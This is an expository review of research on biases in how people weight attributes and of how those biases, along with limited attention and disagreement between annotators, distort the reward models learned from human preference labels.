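Marttunen and colleagues found five experiments on splitting, all of which reported a difference between split and unsplit weights. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training would reduce this bias in people weighing options for regulating a Finnish lake and river system. The bias appeared even among people they had told to avoid it. Some of the students treated the task as a calculation to minimise the bias,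 so a smaller bias after training might not mean that the weights were closer to what people valued.

### Averages and ranks

Much of the early evidence consisted of average weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages do not describe individuals. If one person gives accuracy 0.8 and readability 0.2, and another does the opposite, each attribute's average weight is 0.5, even though neither person weights the two equally. With n attributes and enough disagreement about which matters most, every average approaches 1/n.

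In an example Pöyhönen gives from a later experiment, people weighted two objectives directly and then weighted their parts. One objective had two parts and the other had four. On average, the objective with four parts got about half the weight when people weighted it directly and .64 when they weighted the parts. But one participant gave it .77 and .79, which is almost perfectly consistent.

This objection is strong against treating near-equal averages as evidence of equalising, but weaker against the splitting bias. The average total weight given to the objective changed between the two formats, so at least some people must have changed their weights. The average cannot show how many did, or whether others moved in the opposite direction.

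Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting an attribute could raise or lower the weight an individual gave it. They suggest that people's numbers mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how much more one matters than another. Pöyhönen reports that someone might score four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 under SMART, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 under Swing. In both cases the person starts from the number the method supplies and moves away in roughly even steps.

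Reporting only ranks can produce a splitting effect even when people don't spread weight equally across the items. Suppose a person values safety at .6 and style at .4, but gives one point to the least important item, two to the next and so on. With two items, safety gets two points and style gets one, so style has a third of the weight. If the form divides style into four items, each less important than safety, safety gets five points and the style items get ten in total, which doubles style's weight to two thirds.

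The same habit can lower a weight. Another person might value safety at .4 and style at .6, made up of .35 for tone and .25 for layout. When style is a single item, it ranks first and gets two thirds of the weight. When style is split, safety ranks first and gets three points, tone gets two and layout gets one, so style's total share falls to a half. Anchoring on an equal split would have raised style's weight, so the falls that Pöyhönen and colleagues observed suggest that such anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

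Ranks can also make stated weights too equal or too unequal. For example, one person's true weights might be .90, .07 and .03, and another's .40, .33 and .27. If both scored the attributes 100, 90 and 80 under Swing, their stated weights would be .37, .33 and .30. The first person's largest true weight is 30 times the smallest, but the stated ratio is only 1.25. The second person's true ratio is about 1.5, so the error is small. If both instead used 30, 20 and 10 under SMART, the stated ratio would be 3, which is far too low for the first person but twice the true ratio for the second.

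The objection therefore removes most of the evidence that average weights gave for the equalising bias. A person's weights can understate large differences in importance, especially when the person starts from 100, but this need not come from a general preference for equality. A developer also cannot correct for this understatement by spreading everyone's weights apart by the same amount.

Averaging is also a problem for feedback on AI, because a reward model learns from many annotators at once. If half of them care most about accuracy and half about readability, a single set of weights for the whole group may be nearly equal even though no individual annotator's weights are. Averaging does not flatten the weights when annotators agree on them.

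### Weights in real decisions

Most of these experiments used students and hypothetical choices. Marttunen and colleagues instead collected weights from 61 published environmental and energy decisions. They looked for equalising in 96 sets of weights from ten decisions with two to four main objectives. The lowest weight averaged .15 and the highest .43. The lowest weight was more than .8 of the highest in only 5% of the sets. They also checked 55 sets in which the main objectives were economic, social and environmental, which would be tempting to weight equally, and only five were close to equal. They concluded that there was no evidence for the equalising bias.

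These results rule out a strong tendency to weight every objective equally, at least in decisions like these, but not a partial pull toward equality, because unequal weights can still be more equal than they should be. With three objectives and a λ of .3, for instance, someone who stated weights of .43 and .15 for two of them would have true weights of .47 and .07. The stated ratio would be about 3 and the true ratio almost 7, and a reader could not tell from the published weights alone which was correct.

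Marttunen and colleagues suggest that students may give more equal weights because they have little interest in the outcome and no clear preferences. The people in the 61 decisions were mostly stakeholders and experts, and some revised their weights after discussion. Paid annotators may be more like the students, since they usually judge answers to questions that someone else asked. Expertise may reduce the tendency, because people with more of it were less likely to divide retirement savings evenly, but it is unknown whether the same is true of importance weights.

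### Ignoring the range

When people state weights, they also take too little account of each attribute's range, the difference between its worst and best levels. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, changed these ranges and found that people adjusted their weights less than multiattribute utility theory requires. Decision analysts call this range insensitivity. The error was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly.

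Marttunen and colleagues give the example of a new option that widens the gap between the lowest and highest costs from €100,000 to €500,000. If each euro still matters as much, the weight of cost should rise from .2 to .56. Someone who leaves it at .2 is treating a euro as worth far less than before. In a real decision about wind farms, one person gave a single point of public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times the weight of €117 million in investment costs. That person may have held this view, or may have been comparing acceptance and cost as general ideas.

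Range insensitivity can make weights too equal or too unequal. Two attributes with very different ranges may need very different weights, and ignoring the ranges can then bring the weights too close together. But if the more important attribute hardly varies between the options, ignoring the ranges can keep its weight too high.

### From stated weights to choices

Pöyhönen points out that someone can say salary is the most important feature of a job and still refuse an otherwise worse job that pays ten Finnish marks more. Similarly, an annotator who says safety matters most may prefer the more readable of two safe responses.

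An annotator who only picks the better response doesn't divide points or assign scores, so a tendency to split points equally or score in even steps can't directly distort the choice. The annotator could still give the attributes nearly equal influence, but experiments on stated weights do not show that this happens. These experiments apply more directly to developers who write rubrics and decide how many points each criterion is worth, because their task is much like that of the students who weighted buses and taxis.

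In their splitting experiment, Weber and colleagues asked people for weights and also derived weights from their judgments of whole options, which is closer to the annotator's task. The objectives described in more detail gained weight in the derived results too, though somewhat less. A form that lists four aspects of style and one of safety might therefore push an annotator's overall choice toward style even if nobody asks for a weight.

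## Experiments that infer weights from choices and ratings

Researchers can estimate how much each attribute counts without asking anyone for a weight. They show a person many cases whose attributes vary, record the person's ratings or choices, and use regression to find the weights that fit them best. For example, someone might rate four responses out of ten:

| | Easy to read | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|
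| Accurate | 9 | 7 |
| Inaccurate | 4 | 2 |

The accurate responses average 8 and the inaccurate ones 3, so accuracy adds 5 points. The easy-to-read responses average 6.5 and the hard-to-read ones 4.5, so readability adds 2. These are the inferred weights for these amounts of each attribute. The calculation works because the design combines each level of accuracy with each level of readability. If all the accurate responses were also easy to read, nobody could tell from the ratings which quality the person cared about.

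When people choose between options instead of rating them, researchers estimate the weights with logistic regression. Random carelessness then shrinks the estimated weights toward zero but does not make their relative sizes more equal.

### Comparing stated and inferred weights

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists ran many experiments of this kind and then asked participants how heavily they had weighted each attribute. Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of the field, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, is the usual source for the claim that people base their judgments on a few attributes but overstate the weight they gave to minor ones. If that is right, stated weights are more equal than the weights people actually use, and a developer would learn more from annotators' choices than from asking them what matters.

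Later researchers argued that people know their own weights better than these comparisons suggested. Reilly and Doherty (1989) used an easier test and found that many students could pick out their own inferred weights from a set that included other people's. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) reports that stated weights and regression led to very similar predictions for people who described their judgments as essentially a weighted sum. Some of the apparent lack of self-knowledge may therefore come from fitting a weighted sum to people who judge in some other way.

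In the meta-analysis *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) combined results from 249 judgment tasks and found that people were fairly accurate on average. They measured accuracy as agreement with a real outcome, which makes the finding less relevant here, because someone can predict an outcome well while misdescribing the weights behind the predictions.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers tested whether a full weighted sum or a shortcut, such as looking at only one attribute, best fitted each participant's choices. The weighted sum fitted best for only 40% of participants.

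For each participant, Morris and colleagues then correlated the reported weights with the inferred ones. The average correlation was .80 in one study of homes, .86 in another and .57 in the study of films. These averages were high partly because about half the participants in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, had used a single attribute and only needed to name it. Excluding those participants lowered the averages to .75, .82 and .52.

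Participants might have worked out their weights from the choices they remembered making, as an observer of those choices could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for estimating the weights accurately. For homes, the participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the inferred weights as the observers' estimates did. For films, they explained five times as much. Participants therefore seem to have had some direct knowledge of how they chose.

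Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used a shorter task. Participants chose one of three options 14 times and then divided 100% among six attributes according to how much each had influenced them. Across choices of homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, the stated weights correlated at about .5 with the weights inferred from the choices. This modest correlation partly reflects the short task, since 14 choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. When the researchers simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly, the correlation was still only .59 to .65.

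The two sets of weights also led to similar predictions, differing in 14% to 17% of the choices, compared with 67% for unrelated weights and 6% to 7% for the simulated people with perfect self-knowledge. In an experiment that people repeated a day or two later, stated weights from the first session predicted 82% of the new choices, and inferred weights predicted 84%. However, both predictions also used the choices to estimate which levels of each attribute the person preferred. As with Dawes's random weights, knowing which direction is better may account for much of the accuracy.

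### What a correlation can miss

These results make it hard to argue that people have little idea of their own weights, but they don't show whether people overstate the importance of minor attributes, because moving every stated weight the same fraction of the way toward an equal split doesn't change its correlation with the inferred weights. Suppose someone's inferred weights are .70, .20 and .10, and the stated weights are .37, .32 and .31. The largest weight is seven times the smallest in the first set and about 1.2 times the smallest in the second, yet the correlation between the two sets is exactly 1.

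Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between inferred and reported weights, which was .12 to .21 on a scale from –1 to 1. Equalising the weights would increase this gap, but so would exaggerating the differences between them.

Inferred weights are not always a reliable standard either. Cash and Oppenheimer inferred swing weights from choices, calculating each attribute's weight as the difference in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these differences across all attributes. But estimation errors nearly always make one level look better than another, so even an attribute that a person ignored would receive some weight. The method can therefore make weights look more equal than they are. By contrast, a model that assumes someone uses only one attribute gives the others no weight, even if they had a small influence.

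The evidence that many people rely on few attributes is stronger than the evidence that they overstate the rest. Half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is as far from equal weighting as possible. Cash and Oppenheimer suspect that making 100 or more choices tires people and pushes them toward simple rules, so the task may have encouraged this. Annotators might do the same, since they also often work through long series of comparisons. That could help if they settled on an important attribute, but not if they looked only at layout.

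### Choosing and matching

Weights also depend on the task. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two schemes for reducing road deaths in Israel, then about 600 a year. The larger scheme would cut deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and the smaller to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% preferred the larger scheme.

Other participants saw the same schemes with a figure missing, such as the cost of the larger one. They had to fill it in to make the two schemes equally attractive, a task called matching. Someone who wrote $40 million would presumably reject the larger scheme at $55 million. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for the larger scheme.

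The larger scheme would save 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people who chose between the schemes were therefore willing to pay at least that much to save a life, while nearly all of those who did the matching task valued a life at less. Both groups faced the same trade-off, but the people choosing gave far more weight to lives.

Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect, where "prominent" means more important, not necessarily easiest to notice. They argue that people look for a reason when choosing, and being better on the more important attribute is a good reason. When matching, people have to give a number, so they must consider how much of one attribute they would give up for the other.

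In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) extended the comparison to other tasks, using pairs of options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality.

| Task | What the person does | Influence of the more important attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picks the better option | Greater |
| Strength of preference | Indicates how much better one option is | Greater |
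| Rating | Gives a score on a scale | In between |
| Matching | Adjusts one option until it equals the other | Smaller |
| Monetary equivalent | Puts a money value on an option | Smaller |

Feedback on AI responses mostly comes from the tasks at the top of the table. A plain preference label records a choice, and the six-point scale for NVIDIA's dataset records strength of preference. If annotators behave like the participants in these experiments, their labels should show larger differences in importance between qualities than matching would. This is evidence against a general tendency for human feedback to make the weights more equal. People may set weights too close together when they state them directly, but the task annotators usually do can push the weights apart.

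The experiments do not show which task gives the right weights. Compared with what people value, choice may exaggerate the difference in importance between qualities, or matching may understate it. Exaggeration would also be an error, since it could lead an annotator to prefer a response that was trivially more accurate over one that was far easier to follow. Choice favours whatever quality the annotator considers most important, so someone who put helpfulness first might give safety too little weight when choosing, even if they would have balanced the two more carefully when matching.

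AI responses also differ on many attributes at once, which could weaken the prominence effect. When options differ on only two attributes, the more important one provides an obvious reason to choose, but with ten, an annotator may have several reasons on each side.

### The scale on which people answer

An attribute can also gain weight because it resembles the answer people have to give. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, asked 77 students to predict the market value of twelve large companies. The students knew each company's market value in dollars for the previous year and its rank by profit. Half of them predicted the value in dollars, and the other half predicted each company's rank by market value.

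Two groups of students predicted the same thing from the same information, but one group answered in dollars and the other in ranks. The previous year's dollar value received .64 of the weight in the dollar group and .32 in the rank group. When one company had the higher dollar value and another had the better profit rank, the dollar group put the first company ahead 72% of the time, compared with 39% in the rank group.

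Slovic and colleagues suggest that people start from the figure already on the scale of the answer and adjust it too little for the other information. To test whether the effect needed such a starting point, they ran a related experiment on university grades with and without numerical answers. Participants read about ten students, each with a letter grade in one course and a class rank in another, and predicted either the grade or the rank of each student in a third course. The researchers then compared pairs of students in which one had the better grade and the other the better rank. Participants predicted a better result for the student with the better grade 58% of the time when predicting grades and 42% when predicting ranks. Other participants saw such pairs directly and only picked which student would get the higher grade or rank. They picked the student with the better grade 56% of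 the time when judging grades and 49% when judging ranks.

The scale therefore had a smaller effect on choices, but it still had some. Fischer and Hawkins likewise found that, for decisions without risk, the scale effect was much weaker than the prominence effect. This suggests that annotators are less prone to this kind of misallocation when they make a simple comparison than when they give a numerical score.

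Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) dispute the claim that changing the task changes the weights. In their experiments, people's preferences between gambles depended on whether they rated the gambles' attractiveness or priced them. But under some conditions, ratings fitted a sum of the probability and the value of the prize, and prices fitted a product of the two, with the same underlying values in both tasks. People may therefore combine information differently without changing how they value each part, and a regression that assumes a weighted sum would wrongly show this as a change in weights.

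### When the worst attribute counts more

A weight may vary even within one task. In *Multiattribute judgment*, Birnbaum (2021) asked 104 students in late 2020 how likely they would be to accept hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. The price ranged from $20 to $10,000. The side effects ranged from sore arms in 5% of people to heart attacks in 1%, and the share of exposed people who still fell ill ranged from 10% to 50%. Some descriptions included all three attributes, while others left out one or two.

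Of the 104 students, 88 reacted more strongly to price when it was the only information they had than when they also knew the risk and effectiveness. The results for risk and effectiveness were similar. This is consistent with people averaging the attributes rather than adding them, because adding would give a change in price the same effect in both cases. When people average, each additional attribute takes a share of the total weight and attenuates the others, reducing the influence of each by the same factor.

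A simple average did not fit either, because the students gave extra weight to a vaccine's worst attribute. In Birnbaum's best-fitting model, .21 of the total weight moves from the attribute with the best level to the one with the worst. He calls this configural weighting because an attribute's weight depends on the configuration of levels it appears with.

| Position of the attribute | Effectiveness | Risk | Price |
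|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three | .17 | .06 | 0 |
| In the middle | .38 | .27 | .21 |
| Worst of the three | .59 | .48 | .42 |

Effectiveness usually matters more than price, but their relative weights vary with the vaccine, so no fixed ratio describes them. For a highly effective and very expensive vaccine, price has a weight of .42 and effectiveness .17. For a cheap and ineffective one, effectiveness has a weight of .59 and price has a weight of 0.

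The model also implies that a serious flaw makes other improvements matter less. For a $20 vaccine whose worst known side effect is a sore arm, reducing the share of people who fall ill from 50% to 10% raises the predicted rating by about 4.4 points. If the vaccine has caused heart attacks, the same improvement raises the predicted rating by about 3 points.

Birnbaum fitted the model to each student separately, and 83 of the 104 gave extra weight to the worst attribute. This pattern could also arise if people use the rating scale unevenly, so that the same difference in opinion looks larger near the top. In 1974 Birnbaum had tested this by asking participants to rate how much they would dislike, rather than like, people described with words such as "malicious" and "intelligent". If uneven use of the scale had caused the pattern, reversing the scale should have reversed the pattern, but bad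 traits still had the greater influence.

The vaccine experiment gives little evidence of equal weighting. Effectiveness had the largest weight for 65 students, price for 21 and risk for 18. Because the students disagreed, the average weights of .38, .27 and .21 are probably closer to equal than the individual students' weights were.

Configural weighting makes equalising harder to detect in feedback on AI. If strong models rarely make factual errors, accuracy will seldom be the worst thing about a response, and a regression with fixed weights may give it little importance. Annotators could still weigh accuracy heavily whenever they notice a serious error. An analyst who saw only the average weight might conclude that they cared about accuracy and readability almost equally.

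### Attributes that people have to find

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers listed the attributes and their levels, so participants could read that a vaccine had caused heart attacks or that a home had a short commute. But an annotator comparing two AI responses has to discover that one contains a false statement, which may take specialist knowledge or a long search.

Cash and Oppenheimer asked participants to choose among three songs described by their tempo, length, decade and three other attributes, and then to listen to the songs and rate them. Excluding ties, only 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with about 33% expected from random picks. The descriptions may have left out what makes a song enjoyable. If so, weights inferred from choices between them would reveal little about what people value when they hear the music.

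When an attribute of an AI response is hard to notice, its inferred weight can fall even if the annotator's values stay the same. Suppose an annotator takes three points off a response for a factual error and one point for a step down in readability, but notices only one error in three. An error then lowers the rating by one point on average, the same as a step down in readability. A regression on the ratings would give the two attributes equal weights, although the annotator cares three times as much about accuracy. The prominence effect would not prevent this, because an annotator who misses the error thinks the two responses are equally accurate and chooses the more readable one.

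## Models of what a preference label loses

Missing factual errors, like the annotator in the example who noticed only one in three, is an extreme case of imperfect perception. People can also notice a difference between two responses but misjudge its size.

### Attributes that annotators see poorly

Let x be the true difference between two responses on one attribute. The annotator perceives s = x + e, where e is random error. The reliability of this perception, written ρ, is the share of the variation in s that comes from real differences:

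ρ = variance of x / (variance of x + variance of e)

If x and e are normally distributed around zero, the best estimate of x is ρ × s. For example, suppose an annotator judges accuracy with a reliability of .3 and has the impression that one response is a full unit more accurate. The annotator should expect a real difference of only .3, because most of the variation in such impressions is error. An annotator who discounts every impression in this way judges the overall difference between the responses to be

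w₁ρ₁s₁ + w₂ρ₂s₂ + w₃ρ₃s₃

Each s is the true difference plus random error, so one unit of true difference on an attribute changes the judgment by w × ρ on average. Regressing the labels on the true differences therefore gives weights proportional to w × ρ rather than w.

| | Accuracy | Safety | Readability | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the annotator values (w) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
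| Reliability (ρ) | .3 | .6 | .9 | |
| Effective weight (w × ρ) | .9 | 1.2 | .9 | 1.33 |

The annotator still values accuracy three times as much as readability, but a unit of either now has the same effect on the labels. In the earlier comparison, response A was one unit more accurate than B and two units less readable, so it should have won by 1. With the effective weights, A gains .9 for accuracy and loses 1.8 for readability, so B usually wins.

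If the annotator instead takes every impression at face value, the judgment is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, and a unit of true difference in a quality changes it by that quality's full weight w. The errors still make the choices more random, but this attenuates all the estimated weights by about the same factor, so their ratio stays at about 3:2:1.

Raters can discount accuracy without meaning to, since overlooking some of the errors lowers its weight in the same way. People also seem to respond less to relevant facts when they are less certain what to do. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, found this pattern in 93% of 30 experiments on economic decisions. Inattention is so common in economic behaviour that Gabaix (2017), in *Behavioral Inattention*, calls it a central theme of behavioural economics.

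Whether discounting flattens the weights depends on which attributes are hard to see. If the reliabilities were .9 for accuracy, .6 for safety and .3 for readability, the effective weights would be 2.7, 1.2 and .3, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest would rise from 3 to 9. If accuracy had a reliability of only .1 and the others stayed as in the table, the effective weights would be .3, 1.2 and .9. These are also more unequal than the true weights, but the result is misallocation because accuracy now has the smallest weight instead of the largest.

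Researchers' measurement error shrinks weights in the same way. If annotators judge accuracy perfectly but the researcher measures it with a reliability of .3, the regression will shrink its weight to roughly 30% of the true value, provided the attributes are uncorrelated. A low inferred weight for accuracy may therefore come from the researcher's poor measurement.

### Attention that varies between comparisons

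An error in a familiar date is easier to spot than one in a long proof, so reliability can differ from pair to pair even for a single attribute. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with one equation for each comparison:

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × true difference

Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference between the two responses' scores. The true difference is how much better A is than B once someone has considered everything relevant. Attention is a multiplier of zero or more. The default covers whatever favours one response regardless of its merits, such as its format or its place on the screen.

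The equation is based on the theory of rational inattention, in which gathering information takes effort and people examine only as much as seems worthwhile. The attention multiplier is the inverse of the effort needed to check a response, so doubling that effort halves the multiplier. Xing treats the equation as a simplification motivated by the theory, not a strict consequence of it.

A comparison can be hard because the two responses are close in value or because a large difference between them is hard to notice. Suppose two responses differ in value by .2 and the annotator pays full attention, with a multiplier of 1. The log odds are .2, so the annotator picks the better response 55% of the time. Now suppose the difference is 4, because one response contains a dangerous error, but the error is so hard to find that the multiplier is .05. The log odds are again .2. A Bradley–Terry model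 would give both pairs the same small difference in score, though the difference in value is 20 times as large in the second pair.

If attention is the same in every comparison and there is no default, the reward model learns the true values multiplied by a constant, which is attenuation. Defaults can do more harm. If a familiar format makes any response that uses it more appealing by a fixed amount, the reward model can add that amount to the response's score and fit the labels perfectly. A developer could not detect this misallocation by checking how well the reward model predicts new labels.

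### How the fitted ranking can reverse

When attention varies, the fitted scores can put responses in the wrong order even if most annotators choose correctly in every comparison. The table uses one version of an example from Xing, in which the true values of three responses are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Chance of choosing the better response |
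|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | .4 | .4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | .2 | .4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% |

This might happen if only A is accurate, which is hard to tell, and B differs from C mainly in its much clearer layout. The log odds are inconsistent, because the first and third rows imply that A is 2.4 ahead of C, but the second row puts it only .4 ahead. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about .98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority preferred A to B and A is the best response. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make these scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

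### Why labels cannot separate value from attention

A more flexible statistical model would not solve the problem, because many combinations of value and attention lead to the same labels. The log odds of .4 in the comparison of A and B could come from a true difference of 1 with attention of .4, or from a difference of 4 with attention of .1. B could even be better by 1, with attention of .4 and a default of .8 in favour of A.

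Xing proves this in general. Choose any true values and any amounts of attention, and set the default for each pair to

default = observed log odds − attention × true difference

The model then reproduces the observed choices exactly. Without defaults, any values that agree with the majority in every comparison can still fit, because dividing the log odds by the assumed difference in value gives the attention required. So if accuracy and readability have equal weight in the labels, we cannot tell from the labels alone whether annotators value the two equally or value accuracy more but have trouble seeing it.

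Low attention makes labels much less informative, even if an analyst knows how much attention annotators paid. Suppose the analyst must decide which of two responses is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. If attention times the true difference is 0.2, Xing's lower bound is 81 labels. With a tenth of the attention, the bound rises to 8,100 labels, and with no attention, no number of labels is enough.

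In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) prove that attention to each attribute can be worked out in their models if people also make choices with only one attribute in view. An online shop may have such data if customers filter products by a single feature. An ordinary preference label covers the whole response and does not separate its attributes in this way. Their method also recovers only how people rank the options on each attribute, not how much better one option is than another.

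### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

In the three-response example, the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to .4 + 2.0 − .4, or 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model they would add up to zero. Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, the data covered 32 models and 15,001 votes. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = .008).

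No single score per model fits the Chatbot Arena votes exactly, but the misfit is small, and attention may not be the cause. People who pay full attention can also create cycles if they disagree. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the classic example in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. A third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. The Chatbot Arena votes also combine the preferences of many people, across many prompts.

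Xing estimated the largest excess of cycles for coding prompts, where careful checking may take the most effort, but that result was not significant (p = .088). There was no excess for mathematics. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakened the overall result (p = .06). An absence of cycles would not have been reassuring either, because a consistent preference for a familiar format doesn't produce cycles.

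### When labels lose strength of preference

Even an annotator who sees everything may have no way to record how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and model B is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far better overall.

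Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only such labels can always select the best model. Two developers may agree on which response is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. They would provide identical labels, so any such method must select the same model for both. If they prefer different models, that choice is wrong for at least one of them.

The proof allows a developer to give each prompt any importance. If the same weights instead apply to every prompt, yes-or-no labels can reveal them when the attributes conflict within a pair. Someone who gives accuracy three times the weight of readability will choose the more accurate response until the other response's lead in readability is more than three times as large as the lead in accuracy. With enough pairs on both sides of that point, an analyst can find the ratio even if the annotator's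 choices are never random. But if one pair differs only in accuracy and the next only in spelling, the analyst can learn which response is better in each pair but not the ratio of the two weights.

An analyst can also estimate the strength of a preference from how often people choose one response over the other. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts a frequency of 73% to a difference in value of 1, and 95% to a difference of 3. This works if choices vary at random and the amount of randomness is the same for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency may instead reflect how obvious the better response is. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without a glaring spelling error to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would give both improvements about the same value.

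When each person's judgment is fixed, how often a response is chosen shows only the share of people who prefer it, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) sets out. If 73% choose A, those people may care a great deal about the difference or hardly at all.

Most datasets cannot provide accurate frequencies for individual pairs. Xiao and colleagues note that usually at most one person labels each comparison. Even with five labels and a true frequency of 73%, the standard error is about 20 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a difference of 1 from a difference of 3. A reward model can combine information from similar pairs, but it has to assume that the pairs provide similar information.

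To measure the strength of preferences directly, Whitfill and Slocum showed five annotators more than 25,000 pairs of responses and asked how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They trained one model on these amounts and another on yes-or-no labels. On new pairs, the first model's mean squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower. This suggests that the labels had lost information about strength, though part of the gap may arise because scores learned from labels aren't tied to amounts of money.

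### Pooling annotators who disagree

Suppose one annotator always picks the more accurate response, a second the safer one, and a third the more readable one. The number of annotators who choose response A over response B then equals the number of attributes on which A is better, whichever attributes those are. A regression on the pooled labels therefore gives all three attributes the same weight, even though each annotator puts all the weight on one.

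Averages of stated weights can hide disagreement in the same way. With labels, the analyst could avoid this by fitting each person's weights separately, but *PEBS* (2026) points out that the standard training objective drops the annotator's identity. The pooled data then look as if they came from one person who picks an attribute at random each time.

Equal weights are the average of the three people's weights, so they may be right here if the aim is to represent them equally. But in general, pooled labels do not recover the average. In the next example, one annotator cares strongly about accuracy and two care moderately about readability.

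| | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's weights | 6 | 1 |
| Second and third annotators' weights | 1 | 2.5 |
| Average weight | 2.67 | 2 |
| Weight inferred from pooled labels | 1.52 | 1.81 |

The last row comes from pairs that differ by one unit on a single attribute. The first annotator, whose weight on accuracy is 6, picks the more accurate response 99.8% of the time. With a weight of 4, the annotator would still pick it 98% of the time, so the labels barely reflect the difference. Accuracy has the larger average weight, but the pooled labels make readability look more important.

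Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that this error can remain even with unlimited labels. They solve this by recording how long each choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers evidence for and against each option until the balance reaches a threshold. This happens sooner when the person has a strong preference, so a quick choice suggests a large difference in value. They prove that choices and response times together recover the average weights, even if each anonymous annotator supplies only one label.

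In simulations, the new method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the pooled Bradley–Terry fit's error levelled off. The new method helped much less on real data from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 means the estimated weights have exactly the right ratio, the pooled fit scored about .993 and the new method .998. Pooling did little harm in this case, although AI responses differ in many more ways than two payments do.

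The method also assumes that all annotators are equally cautious. Reading times would complicate it, because long responses take longer to judge. Response times also can't reveal an error that nobody saw. An annotator who overlooks a false statement may quickly choose the more readable response, and the speed will make that mistaken preference look strong.

### Hidden context and Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions. They prove that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count. Their version of this voting rule scores each response by its average chance of winning against the alternatives.

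Borda count depends on how often a response wins, not on how much each win matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose this information has a value of 10 for the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 for the others, who find it inconvenient. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or +1.2, but 80% of users prefer responses without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

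If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the fitted scores normally still rank responses by their average value. When it affects some responses more than others, the fitted ranking can be wrong even if a majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can then always recover the correct ranking from the comparisons alone. They also warn that average value is not always the better guide, because it can give great influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

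Pooling can favour a compromise that nobody is enthusiastic about. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which equal numbers of three types of people value summaries as follows.

| Summary length | First type | Second type | Third type | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
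| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, but it ranks first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. The margin is tiny, and the result can depend on which responses are in the dataset. In another example, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher.

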